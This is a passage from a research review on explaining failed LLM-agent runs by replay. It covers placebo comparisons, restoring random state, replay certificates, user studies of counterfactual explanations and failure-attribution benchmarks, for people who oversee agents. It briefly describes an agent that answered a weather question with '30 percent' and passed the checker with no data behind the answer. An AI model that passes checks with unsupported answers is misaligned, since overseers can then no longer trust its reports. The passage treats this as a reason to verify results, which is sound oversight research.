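| Steps tested | Chance of at least one false repair, p = 27.7% | Steps wrongly held responsible, on average | Chance of at least one false repair, p = 3.5% | Steps wrongly held responsible, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 6.2 | 66% | 1.0 |
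| 66 | over 99.9% | 41 | 99.9% | 6.7 |

These values are illustrative, because they come from one benchmark with small models as agents and are averages over failures that may differ a lot. If some failures always recovered and the rest never did, the false-repair rate would stay at 27.7 percent however many replacements one tried. For a single step, the average rate therefore lies between 27.7 and 62 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues' data suggest that differences between tasks matter. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of being solved, five tries would solve 88 percent of them, but the actual figure was 52.9 percent.

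A stricter rule, such as DoVer's requirement that two of three replays of the same correction succeed, reduces false repairs. Under this rule, a useless correction passes 19 percent of the time at the higher value of p and 0.4 percent at the lower one. Finding out which figure applies to a given step requires replaying the original action there.

Even with a placebo, a few replays give only weak evidence about one case. Suppose a correction succeeds in three of five replays and the original action succeeds in none of five. If the correction made no difference and three of the ten replays would have succeeded anyway, all three successes would be among the replays with the correction one time in twelve. An investigator who tests dozens of steps will see several results like this by chance, so the correction that does best needs to be tested again in new replays before anyone relies on it.

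The placebo can also show that a correction does harm. In one of Canale and Soulis's failed runs, the only thing wrong at the end was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. One model proposed raising an earlier refund from €2.66 to €12.26 instead. None of the five replays with this change succeeded, while three of five succeeded with the original refund. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) counts such cases separately. It continues each run from the same state with and without a recovery step, and counts a *rescue* when only the continuation with the step succeeds and a *harm* when only the one without it succeeds.

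Luan and colleagues' results show why the comparison with plain luck is needed. They restarted the whole task up to three times for each of 536 failed runs. Plain reruns repaired 6.9 percent of the failures. Reruns after the agent reflected on its failed answer repaired 4.3 percent, and reruns with advice from a critic model repaired 3.7 percent, so a success after such feedback doesn't show that the feedback helped. A single correction aimed at a suspicious step repaired 20.2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for a correction at a random step. This is good evidence that the targeted method works, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step, because the targeted corrections also contained better instructions.

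A successful run may also leave the original fault in place. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they failed to extract the weather data from the web pages. In a plain rerun, they answered "30 percent" and the checker accepted it, although they still had no data and said they had relied on general historical patterns. A placebo would not reveal this in a single run, so somebody has to read how the new run reached its answer.

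### Restoring the right state

A replay has to recreate everything that can affect the rest of the run. Files and databases are obvious examples, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a less obvious one in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, as a real server might time out. They saved 24 states in the middle of runs and restored each one five times. They checked the copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the saved data, and all of them matched. They then continued every run with a fixed script in place of a language model.

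In all 24 states, the five copies behaved identically. But they differed from the continuation of the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

The copies differed from the original run because of how the simulator generated random failures. A simulator usually reads its random numbers in order from a sequence that is completely determined by a starting value, the seed. The saved data did not include the position in this sequence, so every copy started again from the first number. If the original run had already used 12 numbers, for example, it would read the 13th next while the copies read the first. The copies agreed with each other because they all restarted from the same place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the original run. Repeating all the recorded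 actions from the start with the same seed also worked, since this uses up the same numbers.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains a failure by replaying it should report a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when both follow the same test policy. The investigator should decide in advance what rate is good enough. The reference must be the live run or one rebuilt from the start, because comparing copies with each other would have missed the error above. They found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay.

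What the certificate has to show depends on the claim:

- *Exact replay* means that the restored run continues identically, bit for bit, when the policy is deterministic and the random numbers are the same. A claim about one particular run needs this, for example that this customer would have received €8 if everything else had been as lucky or unlucky as it was.
- *Distributional replay* means that restored and original runs have the same probabilities of continuing in each possible way when the random numbers are fresh. This is enough for the claim that opening the 2026 policy makes a correct refund more likely.

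Reading the random sequence from the wrong place prevents exact replay, but distributional replay may still be possible because tools still fail 5 percent of the time. However, five copies that start from the same wrong place all encounter the same tool failures, so they provide much less information than five independent replays.

Exact replay may be impossible when an outside company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to test the actual service before claiming exact replay. For distributional replay, the investigator has to show that the success rates of restored and original runs differ by less than a margin chosen beforehand. This takes many runs, because a few could fail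 to reveal a real difference.

In the experiment with 24 states, the script repeated a failed tool call until it worked, up to ten times, and the final result was the same in every version of every state. The experiment therefore shows that matching hashes can hide a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference would have led to a wrong explanation. A language model might try another approach after a failed call, which could change the result, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

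Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined real failures, though again without running a model. They re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They did this twice with the archive's declared settings and twice with the random-number generator reset before every interaction. The table shows how many runs they could reproduce under each of three standards.

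| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and checker's verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and checker's verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Checker's verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run did not finish within the time limit, so its end state is unknown. The choice of settings changes the number of runs that meet the strictest standard by 26, but the difference is only four when the printed text doesn't have to match. Most of the text mismatches were harmless in themselves. They occurred because the agents had printed their login tokens, and AppWorld gives each token a random expiry time.

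The strict standard excludes nearly all of the more complicated runs. With the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did, and none of the 20 that used several apps. An investigator who keeps only perfectly reproducible failures may end up explaining mostly simple ones. Liu and Lu did not measure whether excluding the other runs would change any conclusion about repairs.

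Loosening the standard isn't safe either, and even the strict standard can miss a difference that affects whether a repair works. One run passed every check under both settings, although the agent had received the same token at all 20 logins in the original run and one reconstruction, and 20 different tokens in the other reconstruction. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logs out with the latest token and tries to create a playlist with the first. The program worked where the tokens were different and failed where they were the same, because logging out had cancelled the only token. A real repair that logs out halfway through could also succeed in one reconstruction and fail in the other. Liu and Lu wrote the program to test this possibility, so we can't infer from it how often real repairs have this problem.

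Restoring the earlier steps of a run perfectly still doesn't guarantee the same failure. Luan and colleagues fed the recorded answers of models and tools back to the agents up to a chosen step, which reproduced that part of the run exactly every time. The same failure then occurred in 81 percent of replays, compared with 68 percent when they reran the whole task. A snapshot of the agent's computer cannot restore external servers. In one case, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but rejected the replay's because it had received too many requests.

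### When a small edit produces a different run

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines why a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, tries to click on things that do not exist, such as a search box on a page without one. At each step, the agent chooses from a list of available actions. To get pairs of runs that differed in only one respect, the researchers took the valid action the agent had chosen at the first step, removed it from the list and let the agent choose again. In 38 percent of cases, the agent then made up an action.

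At the next step, the altered and original runs chose the same action in only 28.1 percent of pairs. Their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 would mean that both pages contain exactly the same words. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs are no longer comparable after a single step, at least for their purpose of swapping the model's internal states between matching runs.

Some of this divergence was inevitable, since removing an action forces the agent to do something else. Aghzal and colleagues report no control in which the agent restarts with an unchanged list, so we can't tell how much of the divergence would have occurred anyway. The word overlap rose again to 0.63 and 0.67 over the following two steps, so by this measure the runs did not keep diverging.

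*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) did include unchanged replays as controls. Gonuguntla restored runs of coding agents partway through and let either the same model or a different one finish the task. The restoration seems to have worked, since 99.99 percent of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same status code as before. This code only reports whether a command succeeded, so the check would miss a command that ran normally but printed different output. Gonuguntla then measured the share of later actions that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the new run into the old one. The table gives the averages for runs restored 30 percent of the way through.

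| Model that began the run | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 14-billion-parameter model | 0.23 | 0.90 |

Both models ran at temperature zero, but unchanged replays of the smaller one still differed so much from its recorded run that most of the 0.94 could have arisen without any switch. For the larger model, most of the difference came from the switch. The two models used different number formats to save memory, which may explain why the smaller one was so much less repeatable. None of the 359 unchanged replays turned a failure into a success or the reverse, but this is weak evidence that outcomes are stable, because the agents solved at most 3 percent of the tasks.

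Two runs that agree at first may still diverge later. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared rewording a task with rewriting it in ways that affect its meaning. Rewrites that affected the meaning left the agent's first action unchanged, but from the second step on, its reasoning moved further from the original. The two kinds of change differed only slightly in how many later steps they affected, by about a sixth of a step on average.

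These results make "the smallest change" ambiguous. It can mean the smallest edit to a step, which is what CausalFlow measures, or the successful run that stays closest to the original. Suppose that at step 3 the refund agent looks up the customer's order history instead of opening the 2025 policy. A remark in the history happens to mention the September memo, and after a dozen further steps the agent pays €8. This edit is no larger than opening the 2026 policy, and both lead to success. But opening the 2026 policy leaves the rest of the run nearly unchanged and points directly to the error, which the order history lookup does not.

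Comparing whole runs would separate the two if we also knew how far unchanged replays differ from the original. If they differ by 0.67 on average, a repaired run at a distance of 0.70 is about as close as we could expect. As with single steps, the comparison should be based on the agent's actions, such as the documents it opened, rather than its wording. The number of replays also matters, because the closest of 50 successful runs will usually be closer to the original than the closest of five.

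If unchanged replays sometimes succeed, the smallest change that leads to success may be none, because the agent can take the same action at the chosen step and be luckier afterward. An overseer can learn from this that the agent is able to do the task but does not do it reliably, which a list of possible repairs would obscure. To find a step that matters, one can look for the smallest edit that raises the success rate by a stated amount above the placebo's.

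### What to report to an overseer

For the refund run, a useful report might begin like this, with invented figures: "When the agent opened the 2026 policy at step 3, 17 of 20 replays ended in the right refund. When it opened the 2025 policy again, 1 of 20 did." The difference is 80 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 52 to 91. The overseer also needs to know:

- How many steps and replacements the investigator tried before finding this one, and whether the 20 replays were new or part of the search.
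- Which model continued the run, and with what settings.
- How the investigator restored step 3, what they compared with the original run, and how often it matched. Liu and Lu add that the comparison should use a copy saved before the checker runs. In ten of their cases, comparing afterward produced a false mismatch, because the software then exported the wrong copy of the data.
- Which parts of the world the replay did not restore, such as live websites or a payment provider.
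- Whether the claim is about this customer's refund or about the agent's success rate. Twenty replays with fresh randomness support only the second.
- How the successful runs reached €8, and how much they differed from the original run compared with the unchanged replays.
- How many replays crashed or ran out of time. Counting them as failures could make a correction look worse than it is, and leaving them out could make it look better.

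## What studies with people have found

An accurate report is useful only if the overseer can use it, and few researchers have tested whether people can. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) cites a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations of AI systems, fewer than a fifth of which tested the explanations on users. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

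In most of the experiments, participants saw counterfactual states, which show when the agent would have acted differently. ACTER's user study is the only one below in which people saw the smallest fixes for failed runs. The others are relevant because an overseer also has to notice defective agents, choose between agents and predict what they will do.

### Finding a flawed agent

The largest benefit was found in an experiment with the arcade game Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. For *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play the game, masking part of one agent's input so that it could not see its own ship. Both agents scored about equally well, and people could not reliably tell by watching which one had the masked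 input.

Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They next studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered the same questions again. Each explanation showed a game screen next to a changed version on which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted.

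Half of the participants saw a changed screen that a neural network had generated by slightly altering the original. The other half saw a real screen, which the researchers had selected from 25 million recorded ones as the most similar to the original on which the agent acted differently.

| | Generated screens | Recorded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
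| Picked the flawed agent afterward | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw before the explanations | 0% | 0% |
| Named the flaw afterward | 60% | 17% |

The drop from 63 to 47 percent could be due to chance, but the recorded screens clearly did not help much. Someone guessing would get both answers right 12.5 percent of the time.

The recorded screens were perfectly realistic, but many differed greatly from the original, with aliens added or missing and sometimes the whole game restarted. In one example the ship itself had moved, which hid the flaw. The generated screens looked less realistic. In a separate test, 30 people rated their realism 4.0 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.0 for real screens. But the generated screens differed little from the original, and the flawed agent's ship never moved. In this case, people learned more from small changes with some visual errors than from large, realistic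 ones.

The flaw also suited the method, because if everything on the screen sometimes changes in the counterfactuals except the ship, the agent probably ignores the ship. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, point out that people can find such a flaw without understanding how the agent plays. Part of the improvement may also have come from a chart that Olson and colleagues showed participants before repeating the questions. It tallied which objects each participant thought each agent was paying attention to, and some participants said it had influenced them most. Both groups saw the chart, so it does not explain the difference between them.

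### Understanding a strategy and choosing an agent

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with three agents that played Pacman. None was defective, but each had learned from a different reward. One earned the most by eating blue ghosts, another earned points only for power pills, and the last earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five situations for each agent, along with the action it chose, and named up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy.

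The 30 people who saw no explanations averaged 0.8 out of 3. The 28 who saw changed screens made with Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18. The 23 who saw screens made with Huber and colleagues' own method averaged 1.65, about twice the average of the group without explanations.

Many of these explanations were probably false. When the researchers fed the changed screens back to the three agents, they took the predicted action in only 46 to 59 percent of cases with the new method and 20 to 28 percent with the older one. Participants still learned something, perhaps because the screens showed which objects tended to matter.

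The comparison may overstate the benefit of the explanations, though. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who had never looked at a changed screen. Nobody in the group without explanations could fail this check, so the 23 who remained in the best group may have been more diligent on average than the people in that group.

The same participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive as long as possible. Neither kind of explanation improved their choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well requires knowing the game as well as the agent. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts. An overseer who correctly learns that an agent prefers to settle refunds quickly could make the same kind of mistake by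 misjudging how often quick refunds are wrong.

The people who understood the agents best, those given Huber and colleagues' method, were less satisfied than those given no explanation. Huber and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but their one-sided test gave p = 0.996, a value so high that the difference clearly ran against the prediction. After the first task, people without explanations rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, while those given the older method rated it at 3.20. Some people complained about visual errors in the changed screens.

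### When an improvement only reaches the level of guessing

An explanation method can outperform other methods and still not be very useful. Frost and colleagues, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether their videos of an agent starting from unfamiliar points helped people recognize its behavior. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. It usually succeeded from the room where it had trained and failed from another. Participants watched ten videos, then picked the agent's real behavior in the other room from three possible continuations.

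People who had seen videos from varied starting points were right 36 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who had seen the moments when the agent was most certain and 4 percent for those who had seen randomly selected runs. Guessing would give 33 percent. Each condition had only ten participants.

The scores were probably low because every video in the two weaker conditions started in the training room, where the agent did well, and one of the wrong answers showed a successful run. The varied videos removed the false impression that the agent always succeeds, but people still could not recognize how it failed. In a further task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point. They were right in 69 percent of cases with the varied videos and in 63 to 64 percent with the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

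### Predicting what an agent will do

In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) asked 121 people to predict an agent's next action in a small grid world. The agent must shoot a dragon, but if trees or walls block its shot, it has to chop them down or go around them. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations. They saw each situation beside two alternatives, one in which the agent would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. They then predicted what the agent would do in ten new situations, without explanations.

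The 63 people who had studied RACCER's alternatives predicted correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the 58 people who had studied alternatives from Huber and colleagues' method. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about one more correct prediction in 20. One possible reason for it is that more of the alternatives from Huber and colleagues' method were false. When the researchers tested both methods on this game, the agent acted as described in all of RACCER's alternatives but in only 58 percent of the other method's.

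The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows that one method works slightly better than the other but not that either works better than watching the agent. When participants had to choose which of two agents would keep costs low or finish quickly, they were right in 53 percent of cases with RACCER and 59 percent with the other method, while guessing would give 50 percent. Like the participants in Huber and colleagues' study, they learned something about the agents that did not help them choose between the two.

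*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used full counterfactual trajectories, though not of failures. At a chosen moment, a simulated car took its second-best action and then followed its own policy for several steps. A video showed this run and the real one together, as two cars that gradually moved apart. Participants judged the agent's preferences, such as whether it prioritized speed or changing lanes, rather than predicting its next action.

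The researchers compared these videos with bar charts that showed how much reward the agent expected from each source, such as speed. A total of 115 people took part in the main experiment:

| What people saw | Correct judgments | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | not reported |
| Scenes with counterfactual videos | 42% | 4.04 |
| Scenes with bar charts | 45% | 3.80 |
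| Scenes with both | 64% | 4.03 |

These percentages are safer to compare with each other than with chance. Amitai and colleagues describe the videos and the charts as better than guessing, but the example question in the paper has two options, which would put guessing at 50 percent.

The videos and charts worked much better together than separately. A video shows where the other action would have led, but not how the agent valued each part of that outcome. The chart adds what the agent expected to gain, but on its own it doesn't show how the gain would come about. A second experiment, in which 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, gave nearly the same results (40, 48 and 63 percent). People always used the combination last in that experiment, so they had more practice by then.

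Participants were about equally confident with all three explanations, although those who saw the combination were right far more often. In the second experiment, 57 percent ranked the videos first, even though the videos helped them less, and 53 percent ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination too confusing.

The choice of moment also mattered. When Amitai and colleagues selected moments by the gap in expected reward between actions, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the car often returned straight to its original path, so the two runs looked almost the same and the viewer learned little. They got more useful videos by selecting moments after which the two runs ended in situations of very different value to the agent.

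### Diagnosing a failed run

ACTER's user study comes closest to an overseer's situation. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online and showed each person ten crashes of a simulated car. Half saw the full fix for every crash, such as slowing down at a certain step instead of changing lanes. The other half saw only which action to change. Both explanations came from ACTER's search, so the groups differed only in whether people learned what the car should have done instead.

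All participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how. The researchers had picked crashes that only one alternative sequence could have prevented. They dropped one of the ten questions because of a display error.

| | Saw the full fix | Saw only the step to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right step | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

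These percentages fit two groups of 30 people who each answered nine questions, or 270 answers per group. The group with the full fix would then have identified 115 steps correctly and the other group 114. For corrections, the numbers would be 46 and 50, so the additional information made no visible difference on either task.

A modest effect could still have gone unnoticed. If we treat all 270 answers as independent, the data are compatible with the full fix having an effect anywhere from 8 percentage points worse to 5 points better on people's corrections, and from about 8 points worse to 9 points better on identifying the step. The true ranges are wider, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

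The study also had no group that saw the ten crashes without an explanation, so we don't know whether the 42 percent reflects something people learned or just common sense about driving.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether ten explained crashes prepare people to diagnose an eleventh. This is a reasonable test for training operators, but an explanation can fail it and still be useful for correcting one run. A working overseer has the explanation of the failure in front of them, and ACTER's fix shows them how the car could have avoided that crash, while the step alone does not.

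The questions also did not test what people knew about the agent. The action that would have prevented a crash depends mainly on the other cars' positions and speeds, so a good driver might have picked it without knowing anything about the agent. Someone who had noticed that the agent usually brakes too late might still have picked the wrong action. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether ACTER's fixes help people predict when the agent will crash again.

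Gajcin and Dusparic think the task may have been too complex for people without expertise, who had to connect several states and actions with an outcome. Studies of counterfactual states, by contrast, usually show one situation at a time. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest testing people who know reinforcement learning, and combining counterfactuals with other explanations. The combination looks promising given Amitai and colleagues' results.

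### More confidence without more accuracy

The full fix did not improve people's answers, but the group that saw it rated it higher than the other group rated the step alone on all eight questions that Gajcin and Dusparic asked. Four of the differences were statistically significant: people found the full fix more useful (p = 0.035), more detailed (p = 0.009) and more actionable (p = 0.047), and they felt more confident that they understood the agent's behavior (p = 0.034). Differences in satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trust were not significant.

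Gajcin and Dusparic find the result for confidence worrying because people might rely on a system they do not really understand. An overseer who feels sure that they understand a failure may also stop investigating too early.

The evidence for this *false confidence* is weak. The tests were one-sided: they tested only whether the full fix was rated higher. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07 for confidence. With eight ratings, some differences may also appear significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and none of the eight met that threshold. All eight ratings favored the full fix, so people probably did prefer it, but it is less certain that it raised their confidence in particular.

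The researchers also asked about confidence only once, at the end, and about the agent in general rather than about each diagnosis. We therefore can't tell whether the participants who saw the full fix were more convinced of their wrong answers, which would do the most damage in practice.

Gajcin and Dusparic relate their finding to Celar and Byrne's experiments on single decisions. In the first, 177 people learned about an app that decides whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical is safe to handle. They saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, then predicted its decision in 16 new cases. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach.

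People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference in ratings came from the wording. Celar and Byrne theorize that a counterfactual makes people imagine both what happened and the alternative from the start, while a causal statement initially makes them imagine only what happened. This could make a counterfactual feel more informative than it is. In ACTER's study, the full fix did contain more information, but people still did no better on new cases.

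However, Celar and Byrne's main findings are about helpfulness and accuracy, and people can find an explanation helpful without being overconfident. In the second experiment, people decided for themselves whether someone was over the limit instead of predicting the app's decision, and counterfactual explanations did make them more accurate.

The distinction also applies to overseers. An overseer who reads "Had the agent opened the 2026 policy, the customer would have received €8" can learn which refund policy is in force, and so judge the next refund correctly, but may be no better at predicting which file the agent will open.

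In the first two experiments the app was always right, and people did better with alcohol, which they knew something about, than with chemicals. In two further experiments the app's decisions and explanations were wrong, and people found the explanations less helpful and made fewer accurate judgments for alcohol than for chemicals. If the same holds for agents, expertise in a task could make it harder to predict an agent that gets the task wrong.

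An experiment with a language model shows a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

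With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Language models making the same kind of prediction gained considerably more from the explanations. Some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would also call police officers' work dangerous.

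Part of the increase in confidence may have come from doing the task a second time. The explanations were GPT-4's account of its own reasoning, and only the altered questions were counterfactual. The study is therefore evidence that plausible text can make people feel they understand a language model, but not evidence that repairs have the same effect.

Amitai and colleagues found no significant differences in confidence between the explanations they tested, so explanations do not always raise confidence. In Huber and colleagues' study, people understood more but were less satisfied. Ratings can thus be too high or too low, so they are a poor substitute for testing what people can do.

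### Working with the explanation at hand

In Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert's *Show Me How* (2025), participants could consult the explanations while they worked, as an overseer would. The 34 participants took the role of patients and used a chatbot that gave counterfactual suggestions for reducing their predicted risk of heart disease. They had to find out why a patient was at risk, how to lower the risk, and what effect a particular change, such as drinking less alcohol, would have. Between 82 and 94 percent of participants completed each task.

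These high figures don't show that the counterfactuals helped, because every participant had them. The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19 percent higher on the tasks than the 14 who had little or no experience with them. Among the experienced users, 65 percent checked the suggestions against charts of the patient's health data, compared with 29 percent of the novices. Yet the novices trusted the chatbot about as much. One participant explained, "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it."

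Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the chatbot too much, but they did not measure this. To do so, they would have had to include some bad suggestions and count how many people accepted them.

Such a test would be especially useful for repairs. An overseer who has the repair does not need to work out how the run could have succeeded, which was the hard part for ACTER's participants. But the overseer still needs to ask how often the agent recovered without the repair, and people who rarely check suggestions probably won't ask.

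None of these experiments gave people a repaired run of a language-model agent. A direct test could divide overseers into four groups: one that sees only the failed run, one that also learns which step to blame, one that sees a repair, and one that sees the repair with the results of a paired placebo. Everyone would then diagnose the failure, predict how often the agent would fail on similar tasks, and state their confidence in each answer. Some of the repairs would be useless changes that succeeded by luck, to show who notices.

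Such an experiment would need to be larger than ACTER's. If overseers' scores typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, researchers would need a little over 60 people in each group, or about 250 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement between two groups. It would be difficult to recruit that many people who oversee agents for a living, and results from amateurs may not apply to them.

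### The studies side by side

| Study | People | What they had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 60 | Find the Space Invaders agent that cannot see its ship | Before and after seeing generated screens | 57% before, 90% after |
| Huber and colleagues | 81 | Name what matters to each Pacman agent | New method or no explanation | 1.65 against 0.8 out of 3 |
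| Huber and colleagues | 81 | Choose the better agent for a goal | New method or no explanation | No improvement |
| Frost and colleagues | 30 | Recognize the agent's behavior in another room | Varied, high-certainty or random videos | 36%, 15% and 4%; guessing gives 33% |
| Frost and colleagues | 57 | Predict success or failure | Varied, high-certainty or random videos | No significant difference |
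| Gajcin and Dusparic (RACCER) | 121 | Predict the next action | RACCER or Huber and colleagues' method | 76% against 71% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic (RACCER) | 121 | Choose the better agent for a goal | RACCER or Huber and colleagues' method | 53% against 59%; guessing gives 50% |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 | Judge what a driving agent values | Counterfactual videos, bar charts or both | 42%, 45% and 64%, with similar confidence |
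| Gajcin and Dusparic (ACTER) | 60 | Identify the step to change in a new crash | Full fix or only the step | 42.59% against 42.22% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic (ACTER) | 60 | Correct a new crash | Full fix or only the step | 17.03% against 18.5%, with higher confidence for the full fix |
| Celar and Byrne, first experiment | 177 | Predict an app's decisions | Counterfactual or causal wording | No difference in accuracy; counterfactuals rated more helpful |
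| Hong and Roth | 28 | Predict GPT-4's answers | Without and with its own explanations | Accuracy 61.4% and 63.4%; confidence 3.21 and 4.38 out of 5 |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 34 | Explain and lower a predicted heart risk | Experienced chatbot users or novices | Experienced users scored 19% higher and checked more often; trust was similar |

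## Diagnosing past failures and supervising live runs

Most participants in these experiments judged short scenes from games and driving simulators. An overseer reviewing dozens of long, failed runs on office tasks will probably give the records to a language model and ask what went wrong. The answer will be fluent and specific even if it is wrong. Researchers check such answers by comparing the step identified as the mistake with a label, or by testing the proposed correction.

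### Agreement with a label

The headline result for Who&When in 2025 was that the best method named the labeled step only about 14 percent of the time. Later methods do considerably better. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared the published scores on the collection's two parts with rules that look only at a step's position and never read the run:

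| Who&When logs | Best rule by position | Best original result | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 from automatically designed teams | 15.9% (first step) | 25.4% | 51.6% |
| 58 from hand-designed teams | 12.1% (last step) | 8.6% | 29.3% |

On the hand-designed teams, the best original result was no better than always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif examined ten published results, six of which clearly beat the positional rules.

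Long runs are harder to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. In one of them, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a different error in the budget but not the hotel figure. With the same language model, five methods found the labeled step in 30 to 36 percent of Who&When cases but in only 3 to 13 percent of these runs. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the only reason. A new method, which also checks whether an agent's instructions already contained the error, reached 24 percent. With newer models, it reached about 30 percent on a sample of 200 runs.

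People find the task hard too. When two annotators independently labeled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in 40 percent of cases, and in 38 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. So a model that misses the label may still have picked a step that a competent person would choose.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying successful runs exactly up to a certain step and then inserting an error, so the origin of each of its 12,326 failures is known. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those agents make themselves.

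### Naming the last step without reading the run

On some collections, a rule that always names the last step scores far better than any model. Naagarajan and Streif built one such collection from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. They label each failure by computing the database state that the correct actions would have produced, then finding the agent's first change to the database after which those actions could no longer produce that state. In the refund run, this would be the payment at step 5, although the earliest mistake whose correction leads to success is at step 3.

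Most of their failed agents never made such a harmful change. They stopped while the task could still have been completed, often by handing the customer over to a human. The convention is to label these failures at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one, so always naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time on three of their sets. Canale and Soulis describe this range as a finding about existing benchmarks, but it comes from these three sets. On two others, where harmful changes were more common, the rule was right only 15 and 41 percent of the time.

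Only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent) in a larger sample had a decisive step that replay could confirm. On such failures, the positional rules did little better than chance.

A low score on these labels can also mean that the model is using a different definition of the decisive step. One language model agreed with 41 percent of the labels on one set and 5 percent on another. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that the point of giving up counts as the decisive step, agreement rose to 85 percent on the first set and 31 percent on the second. An overseer who asks for "the decisive mistake" without defining it may likewise get an answer based on a different definition.

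Many label-based methods never test their answers. The model in *Who Broke the System?* looks for a step whose correction would have reversed the failure, but only by reasoning about the log. RAFFLES, which achieved the 51.6 percent on Who&When, also works from the log alone, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out. *VERSE* (2026), which re-executed recorded runs, concludes that finding the step that caused a failure requires execution, because reading a record identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

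### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

In *ReplayRCA*, published in October 2026, Canale and Soulis score diagnoses by replay. The diagnosing model receives the agent's task, its tools, the complete record of the run and the fact that it failed, but not the reason. It must name one step and one replacement action. The software replays the run from that step five times with the replacement and the same agent. The score is the success rate of these replays minus that of the paired placebo.

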